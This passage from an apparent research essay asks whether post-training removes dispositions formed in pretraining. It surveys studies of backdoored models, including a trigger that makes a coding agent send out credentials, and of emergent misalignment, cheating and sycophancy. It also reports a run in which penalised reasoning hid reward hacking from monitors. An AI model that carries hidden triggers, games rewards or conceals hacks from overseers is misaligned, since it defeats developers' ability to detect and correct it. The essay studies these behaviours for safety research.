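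Minder and colleagues conclude from their results that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". They tested one kind of SFT on models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to show that no form of post-training can do this.

### Evidence of broader change

If post-training changed only the Assistant, a post-trained model should still predict other people as well as its base model does. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' responses.

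Base models in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

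Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers than base models, which would make them worse at predicting variable human behaviour. Binz and colleagues show that this certainty can't fully explain the models' worse predictions, because their most likely answers also matched people's choices less often. The differences were largest in language and reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human biases that base models had captured.

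The coin-toss result and this one both show that post-training affects text that isn't the Assistant's. Neither shows that models have lost the ability to simulate people, since a model can represent a bias and still favour the correct answer. Post-training can also improve predictions of people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of these experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

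In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a removable filter over a neutral core. Lin adds that the core was never neutral, because pretraining text has its own norms and omissions. The claim about neutrality is compatible with the persona selection model. The claim about weights is true but doesn't show how deep the change goes, since DPO also altered shared weights when it made GPT-2 less toxic, yet left the toxic value vectors in place.

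Lin's main example, DeepSeek-R1, supports a position between the two extremes. Its refusals on Chinese political topics come partly from filters in the official app and partly from the weights, so running the downloaded model outside the app avoids only some of them. Independent groups have reduced the rest by further fine-tuning or by editing selected weights, and report that the model kept most of its reasoning ability.

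## Does a small weight change leave unwanted dispositions in place?

Preference training and reinforcement learning move a model's weights only slightly, and some tendencies from pretraining survive them. It's tempting to join these two findings into an argument against trusting post-training:

1. Post-training changes the weights little.
2. It therefore leaves most of the structure from pretraining intact.
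3. Intact structure keeps an unwanted disposition available.
4. So developers can't rely on post-training to remove the disposition.

The first premise, that the weight change is small, holds for most of the DPO and RL steps measured so far. It is less well supported for SFT, which has changed the weights by as much as 29%. The rest of the argument has bigger problems, although its conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

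### Small changes that add up

Take a unit that multiplies 4,096 inputs by 4,096 weights and adds up the results. Suppose every input has size 1, and training shifts every weight by $10^{-5}$, upwards where the input is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum then moves by

$$4096\times10^{-5}\approx0.041$$

Coordinated shifts can reverse the order of two options that were 0.03 apart, even though a weight of 0.02 moves by only 0.05%. Together they move the sum by about 0.041, which is 64 times the 0.00064 that shifts of the same size in random directions would typically produce.

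In bf16, a shift of $10^{-5}$ to a weight near 0.02 could be lost to rounding. But if 336 of the weights each move one bf16 step in the right direction, the sum also moves by 0.041, and a comparison of the two files would count the other 92% of the weights as unchanged.

A single reversal like this matters only if the margin is narrow and the model always takes the top option. If it samples instead, the original top option's probability falls only from about 50.7% to 49.7%. But a real network has thousands of such sums in every layer, and training can push many of them in the same direction.

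So (2) doesn't follow from (1) and needs its own evidence, such as the toxic value vectors that DPO left in place in GPT-2 medium. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) took the SVD of the output matrix in Qwen2.5 1.5B and found that both the base and instruct versions contained groups of words too offensive to print, even though post-training had rearranged other groups in the same matrix. This supports (2) for vocabulary, but provides little evidence about whether either version tends to use those words.

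### A stored capability and a disposition to use it

A model may be able to write insults without being inclined to. Premise (3) doesn't separate ability from inclination, because "available" might mean that the model still misbehaves in some untested situations, or only that further training could make it misbehave. The second is true of almost any capable model, so it suggests a stored disposition only if the model learns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

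Some evidence suggests that pretrained structure makes bad dispositions easier to acquire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Without intervention, about a quarter of a model's answers were misaligned. Blocking a set of directions in the activations during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.024%, even after two passes through the data. Blocking the same directions in a model that was already misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment.

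The directions existed before the fine-tuning, so a model can have them without having the disposition. Once the disposition had formed, most of it no longer depended on them. Finding a pretrained structure intact therefore doesn't establish that a disposition is still there, and if it is, disabling the structure may not remove it.

### Planted behaviours under later training

Researchers can test (4) directly by planting a behaviour and then trying to train it away. In the best-known early case, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the models wrote vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026), that behaviour stayed active through PPO training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

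Zhan and colleagues tested a more ordinary case, in which a developer trains a model for programming work without knowing that it has a hidden behaviour. A trigger in the code made the model try to send out a file of credentials. The developer ran 3,000 SFT updates on successful work, then 150 steps of GRPO. The table gives the share of 100 triggered inputs on which the model misbehaved.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After RL |
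|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour by accident, and RL did not change the rest. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, but the test used 100 inputs, so the increase could easily be chance.

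In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead trained directly against behaviours they knew about. One version of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Another had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After suppressing each behaviour, the researchers tried to bring it back with more of the data that had caused it. They also trained the cheating model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

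| Stage | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (70.3% when planted), after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Cheating, after unrelated training | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Cheating, after 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Misaligned answers (29.5% when planted), after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Misaligned answers, after 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

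PEARL is He and colleagues' variant of GRPO. It collects bad answers from the misbehaving model and cuts them off at random points, and the model being trained then continues from the cut. The reward depends only on the continuation, so the model learns to recover partway through a bad answer. He and colleagues designed it this way because earlier work had found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

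I think the researchers' description of SFT's suppression as shallow and easily reactivated is too harsh for the cheating model. Before anyone planted the behaviour, GPT-OSS followed the hint on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. All three methods brought the rate far below that, and it stayed below 26.1% after the unrelated training. So the training also weakened a tendency that the researchers hadn't planted.

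The rebound is also not compared with how readily the original model learned to cheat. The original model went from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating. The model suppressed with SFT reached only 35.5% after 2,000 such examples. Unless the two runs differed in some important setting, the suppressed model learned to cheat less readily than the original had, which would be unexpected if the behaviour were only dormant.

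Good behaviour can be durable too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety (S) and then for helpfulness (H). It measured how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S\text{ then }H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

A value of 0 means the helpfulness training completely undid the safety training, and 1 means it did no damage. The gains largely persisted for every starting model. But *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later training on harmless data eroded an installed behaviour, though less when it had been installed during midtraining. That result comes from a single training run.

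### Whether denser changes erase more

Whether an update removes a behaviour depends on the update's direction relative to the inputs that trigger the behaviour, so SFT needn't be safer than RL just because it changes most of the stored weights. In the sum of 4,096 terms, suppose all the inputs are 1, and training moves half of the weights up by 0.01 and the other half down by 0.01. Each weight moves a thousand times as far as before, but the sum doesn't change.

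Denser updates didn't consistently work better in these experiments. SFT erased far more of the planted credential theft than RL did, but its suppression of broad misalignment was less durable than RL's, and the two methods differed little on cheating. *Shared SFT Lessons* found that behaviours survived later training about equally well whether full fine-tuning or LoRA had installed them. These studies didn't count how many weights each method changed, so they test the choice of method more than density itself.

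### What the reward selects for

A better guide than the number of changed weights is whether training penalises the behaviour. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective raises the probability of each answer in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. For a weak update, where $\beta$ is large, the share of answers that show some trait $z$ therefore changes by about

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]\approx\frac{\text{Cov}(z,r)}{\beta}$$

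Suppose 10% of answers have a trait and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.6. The covariance between the trait and the reward is $0.1\times0.9\times0.1=0.009$. With $\beta=10$, one update raises the trait's share to 10.09%, and further updates add to that. If both groups of answers received the same average reward, the formula would predict no change. The formula leaves out generalisation, where training on one kind of answer also changes others.

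This is close to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied that equation to features inside a model during GRPO on school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction in which the feature would change, but not by how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a similar method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

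RL can't penalise a behaviour whose trigger never appears in training, which would explain why the planted credential theft survived RL. RL can even strengthen a disposition that it doesn't reward. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found this for an implanted disposition in some model families but not others.

One training method can also have opposite effects on different behaviours. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested methods that train a model to agree with itself across related prompts or samples, without telling it which answers are right. One of these methods, matching the model's internal activations, cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) by an average of 55 percentage points and broad misalignment by 17 points, but raised sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's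 mistakes) by 19 points.

Africa and Mani think sycophancy grew because it is the same from one prompt to the next, while reward hacking takes many forms. Their sycophantic models often flattered users even on the neutral prompts used to generate the training targets. Training a model on its own answers can reinforce any unwanted behavior in those answers.

### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which a penalty made misbehaviour harder to see. The run was not part of the training of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. The training signal had access to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

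Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The 61% figure refers to words rather than hacks. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

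This supports (4), but is unrelated to how far the weights moved. The penalty applied to the visible reasoning, so the visible reasoning changed. A larger update under the same penalty might have hidden the hacking more thoroughly.

### Filtering, unlearning and more reinforcement learning

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem in (2) and (3), because the unwanted structure never forms. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtering didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

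"Deep Ignorance" compares filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. The two worked about equally well at first. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the post-training methods could withstand.

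Models trained on filtered data still used a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no defense O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

Knowledge is also much easier to filter out of pretraining data than a disposition. Facts about a virus appear in documents that a filter can recognise, whereas deception and flattery appear throughout novels, news and ordinary conversation. When Tice and colleagues removed most documents about AI, misaligned choices after post-training fell only modestly. Filtering also can't prevent a disposition that post-training creates, and it requires pretraining the model again.

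Unlearning tries to remove something a model has already learned. He et al. tested a simple form, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on examples of the bad behaviour while keeping it low on normal ones. In GPT-OSS 20B it left cheating at 44.7%. In Qwen3 4B it cut cheating to 0.6%, but the model also lost the ability to answer the questions with hints, getting only 0.7% of them right. More careful methods avoid some of this damage, but O'Brien et al. report that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

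More reinforcement learning helps only if the model sometimes does the right thing. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all the answers earn the same reward. The cheating version of Qwen3 4B answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly. If all questions were equally hard, about two thirds of groups of four answers would contain no correct one. GRPO left cheating at 74.8% and lowered the model's accuracy on normal questions.

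A short round of SFT beforehand, PEARL's partial answers and, surprisingly, the unrelated reasoning examples all fixed the failure. After SFT on those reasoning examples, the failed model cheated only 5.2% of the time, so training can remove most of a behaviour without targeting it.

PEARL's best configuration kept broad misalignment at or below 0.3% even after 18,000 examples of insecure code, while GRPO with the same group size but no partial answers reached 3.2% after 2,000. PEARL's result is the strongest in favour of more RL, but the method depends on the developer knowing about the behaviour, having examples of it and being able to score it. For the narrower cheating behaviour in Qwen3 4B, SFT on targeted examples was more durable than PEARL against a large attempt to bring the cheating back. None of these methods addresses a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

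### How far the evidence extends

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short training runs on open models, most of which have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Zhan and colleagues used 150 steps of RL, compared with more than 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Longer training could gradually remove a leftover behaviour, or strengthen it if it happens to correlate with reward.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the production models. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly on tests of misaligned choices, refusals and reward hacking. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as RL, but warns that this may not hold for other model families.

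That comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, because it doesn't include the pretrained models on their own. Models with similar average scores could also behave differently in rare situations.

Planted behaviours are also an imperfect stand-in for tendencies learned in pretraining. A behaviour planted by a short fine-tuning run on one subject may be easier to remove than a tendency learned from billions of documents, or it may be harder to remove because its designers chose it to be strong. A closer test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in one unwanted tendency and put both through a full production post-training pipeline, including long RL. The experiments by Tice and colleagues come closest, but they stopped after DPO.
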